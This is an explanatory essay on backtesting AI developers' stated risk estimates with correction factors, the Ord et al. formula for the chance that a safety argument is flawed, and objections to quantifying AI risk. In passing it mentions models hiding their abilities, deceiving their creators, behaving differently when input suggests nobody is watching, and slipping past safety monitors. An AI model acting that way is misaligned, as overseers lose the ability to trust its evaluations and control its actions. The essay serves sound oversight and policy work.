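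Suppose a developer makes 100 claims and gives each a 1% chance of failing. The expected number of failures is one. If five fail, the outcome ratio and the correction factor are both 5. If the estimates were right, five or more claims would fail only about 0.3% of the time, so the developer was almost certainly too optimistic, but the size of the error remains unclear.

| Claims, each with a stated 1% chance of failing | Expected failures | Actual failures | Correction factor | 95% interval |
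|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 400 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 3.1 to 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 5 | 3.7 to 6.6 |

These intervals assume that the failures are independent. If one new trick defeats five safeguards in the same week, the five failures are closer to a single observation. Checking smaller stated risks takes more claims. If a developer gives each of 100 claims a 0.1% chance of failing and none fails, the true failure rate could still be 30 times the stated one.

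For larger risks, the factor should multiply the hazard rate, which is the chance that something happens in the next month if it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of AI catastrophe, uses the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. This adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. A correction factor of 5 raises the yearly total to 0.6 and the probability to 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. Multiplying the 11% by 5 would give 55%, which is too high. Multiplying probabilities directly can also give results above 100%, which cannot happen when the factor is applied to the hazard.

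If a risk model predicts small accidents as well as catastrophes, it can also be checked against the number of small accidents. Suppose a developer expects its agents to break into outside systems twice a year, and estimates that each break-in has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to catastrophe. The estimated annual risk of catastrophe is then 2 in 100,000. If ten break-ins occur in a year, the corrected estimate is 1 in 10,000. But this corrects only the frequency of break-ins. The chance that one leads to catastrophe is still the developer's guess, and it could be wrong by far more than a factor of 5.

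### Adding the risk that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The argument might rest on a mistaken theory, a model that leaves something out or an arithmetical slip. The total risk therefore has two parts:

risk = chance the argument is sound × stated risk + chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed

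Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's safety argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, to the total risk, whatever risk the developer states.

| Stated risk | Total risk | Increase | With a constant factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | None | 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 530 | 1.9 times | 1 in 200 |
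| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 920 | 11 times | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 1 in 200,000 |

No constant factor can correct estimates of every size. A factor of 11 would correct a stated risk of 1 in 10,000 but leave a stated risk of 1 in a million about 90 times too low.

However low the stated risk, the total never falls below 1 in 1,000, so the formula works rather like a nuclear regulator's claim limit. The formula also changes which safety work is worth doing. Reducing a developer's stated risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million lowers the total by less than a tenth, while checking the argument enough to cut the chance of a flaw from 10% to 5% lowers it by almost half.

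Ord and colleagues use the record of mistakes in other fields to suggest how often arguments are flawed. One analysis estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

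Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, but they also describe a flaw in the safety argument for an older particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to calculate that its chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times that limit. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though observers can only exist on planets that have survived. The corrected analysis gave an even lower risk.

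Backtesting could provide an estimate of the chance that an AI safety argument contains a flaw. If 5% of a developer's claims about safeguards turn out to be wrong, and a safety argument needs four independent claims of this kind to be true, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a checklist of ways such an argument can fail, including unknown abilities of attackers, interactions with other technologies, and overconfidence in the tests. A checklist can help reviewers find flaws, but it does not show how many they have missed.

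The risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone would have much idea of it for a particle accelerator, and they suggest working backwards from the risk that society would accept. Suppose a regulator tolerates a total risk of 1 in 10,000 and thinks the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed. Even if the stated risk is zero, the risk given a flaw must be no higher than 1 in 1,000. The developer would then have to explain why the model would still be that safe if its safety argument failed, perhaps because the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe or because someone would notice the problem in time.

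A second, independent argument can reduce the total considerably. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and the added risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But a model that can hide its abilities could invalidate several arguments at once. Much of Anthropic's August 2026 case depends on the claim that its models can't hide their abilities, so treating its arguments as independent would make the total far too low.

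Bishop and colleagues use the same formula and show how the estimate changes as a system operates safely. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. At first, the worst-case estimate comes mostly from the other 20%. After about 1,000 uses without an accident, the worst-case estimate for the next use falls to 1 in 10,000, because a very dangerous system would probably have failed by then. Popular AI models reach 1,000 uses almost immediately, but ordinary conversations provide little evidence about failures that occur only when a model has unusual access or its input suggests that nobody is watching.

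### Objections to a correction factor

A verbal estimate such as "very low" must be converted to a number before it can be multiplied by a correction factor such as 5. Developers could attach a range of probabilities to each phrase, as the British government does when it ranks threats in its National Risk Register. A phrase's meaning could also come from a record of outcomes. If a developer calls 100 events "very unlikely" and eight of them happen, the phrase has meant about 8%. This second method works only for events that happen often enough to count, so it would not give a probability for a "very low" risk of global catastrophe.

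Accuracy on small claims may not carry over to predictions about catastrophes. A company could be good at predicting whether testers will break its filters but bad at predicting whether a model will deceive its creators. This objection is weaker when the small claim is part of the argument about catastrophe. If a developer's estimate relies on a monitor catching 99% of dangerous actions and the monitor catches 95%, the share that gets through is five times what the developer assumed, which raises the risk of any catastrophe the monitor was supposed to prevent.

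Models may also change before enough data exists. If a developer makes 20 testable claims in each risk report and publishes a report every three to six months, it needs 15 to 30 months to reach 100 claims. By then it will have replaced the models in the first report several times. Combining claims from several companies would be faster, but it would hide differences between careful and careless ones. A correction factor may still apply to newer models if the bias comes from the people making the estimates, as it seems to with transport projects, but nobody knows whether that is true of AI developers.

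Developers may lower their estimates to offset the factor. Suppose 5% of a company's claims fail. The company used to state a 1% risk of failure for each claim, and the regulator multiplied by 5. The company now states 0.2%, so the corrected figure is only 1%. The regulator will discover this after the next 100 claims, when five failures against an expected 0.2 give a factor of 25, but the company may have released its model by then. The company could also add easy claims. If it combined 100 ordinary claims with 900 that were certain to hold, and stated a 1% risk for each, it would expect ten failures and have five, which gives a factor of 0.5. Outsiders should therefore choose the claims and score each type separately.

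Finally, a wrong factor can look precise. A reader who sees only a corrected risk of "1 in 2,000" can't tell that the factor came from five failures. Applying the factor's 95% interval to a stated risk of 1 in 10,000 gives a range from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 900. Publishing that range next to the original estimate would let readers undo the correction, as physicists can with the Particle Data Group's scale factor. Leaving the estimate alone amounts to using a factor of 1, which could also be wrong.

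### Whether to put numbers on AI risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but no past events are similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can use physics and data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but no such theory links small AI accidents to large ones. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

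They support this with a forecasting tournament held in 2022. AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while experienced forecasters with good records gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts answered 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave answers close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and payments for persuading others.

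Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a track record can show which forecaster is right. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse. But the number is that large because their example covers events of every probability, so the 1% floor changes very few forecasts. If a regulator looked only at claims with a stated risk of 1% and the true risk was 0.1%, a thousand claims would normally be enough to show the error, because about one would fail instead of ten. Their objection still holds for extinction, because nobody could observe it and then score the forecasts.

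They also argue that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, or the risk if it is, so anyone who allows for this is guessing. This applies directly to the formula of Ord and colleagues. The risk given a flaw would indeed remain a guess, but a history of failed safety arguments could give a rough chance of a flaw from outside the model. Ord and colleagues reply to a similar worry by applying their method to their own paper. In one example, they raise a stated risk of 1 in a billion to 1 in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the original figure should stand, the weighted average of the two is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated risk.

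Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters probably overestimate the danger, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. A correction for developers would usually raise their risk estimates, because they have products to sell. Backtesting might well produce a factor below 1 for some people in these groups.

Their conclusion is narrower than the title of their essay may suggest. They are concerned that governments would restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers that nobody can justify. They do not object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful for policy. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to a developer that multiplies its own estimate by 5 before deciding on a release, but it does apply to a regulator that blocks the release because of the result.

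SaferAI, the organisation behind both Touzet's and Stelling's papers, argues for quantifying the risk. Touzet and colleagues want developers to map each path from a hazard to harm and then estimate the likelihood and severity of its steps. They argue that both parts are needed, because scenarios alone cannot support real decisions about trade-offs and estimates alone leave dangers out. In one system they propose, independent experts would audit the developers' models and regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also starts from the methods used for nuclear plants and other complex systems.

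Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that precise numbers are not always feasible. They point out that nuclear power, aviation, finance and the other industries they studied all combine probabilities with firm rules that apply whatever the probabilities are. They want research into AI systems with provable safety properties, so that regulators could demand similar guarantees for the worst outcomes.

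They also cite evidence that risk modelling has made finance safer. But the German banks' default estimates fell when capital requirements depended on them, which is a reason for caution about relying on this evidence. It helped there that the estimates could be compared with actual defaults. For AI, this favours first quantifying the parts of an argument that can be tested against outcomes.

Some quantities in AI risk estimates have never been measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, for example, depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the monthly hazard. A correction factor cannot help with such a quantity, because there is no estimate with a known error and no outcome to compare one with. The total probability of catastrophe depends on several such quantities, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distrust it. Their argument is much weaker against a stated probability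 that a filter will fail within 90 days.

### What developers would have to publish

Backtesting could begin without any new theory, but developers would have to record their claims in a different form.

| What to publish | Why backtesting needs it |
|---|---|
| A probability for each claim, with a deadline and a definition of failure | Nobody can score "we believe the safeguard is effective" |
| The result of every claim, including those that held | Failures attract attention, so a record of known failures alone would exaggerate the factor |
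| How thoroughly the developer searched for failures | If it finds only half of them, five known failures mean about ten real ones |
| The first estimate as well as the final one | Reviewers correct some errors before publication, which hides them from the record |
| New ratings of old models, using later evidence | A higher rating for a newer model may reflect greater ability instead of an earlier mistake |
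| The claims that each safety argument depends on, and the estimated risk if each is false | The formula of Ord and colleagues needs both |

A developer could measure how well its monitors detect break-ins by planting test cases. If staff hide 20 simulated break-ins among real transcripts and the monitors find 10, the monitors probably miss about half of the real break-ins too, provided the simulations are realistic.

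Anthropic's 2026 policy already requires part of this. Each risk report must describe the safeguards in place, and the next one must discuss noteworthy changes and lapses. The company also sets public safety goals and promises to grade its progress on them. But the policy does not require probabilities, and the review of past reports does not include scoring their estimates. An outside organisation checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but the policy states that this check will not cover substantive outcomes.

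Some claims would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact chance that a particular attack will defeat a filter. The developer could give these to an outside reviewer in advance, and the reviewer could later publish only the number of claims and the expected and actual numbers of failures. Governments already receive some risk assessments. As METR explains, California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Developers that follow the European Union's code of practice update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Adding ten scored claims to each quarterly summary would give a regulator 400 claims a year from ten companies, enough to distinguish a correction factor of 5 from one of 2 if the failures were independent.
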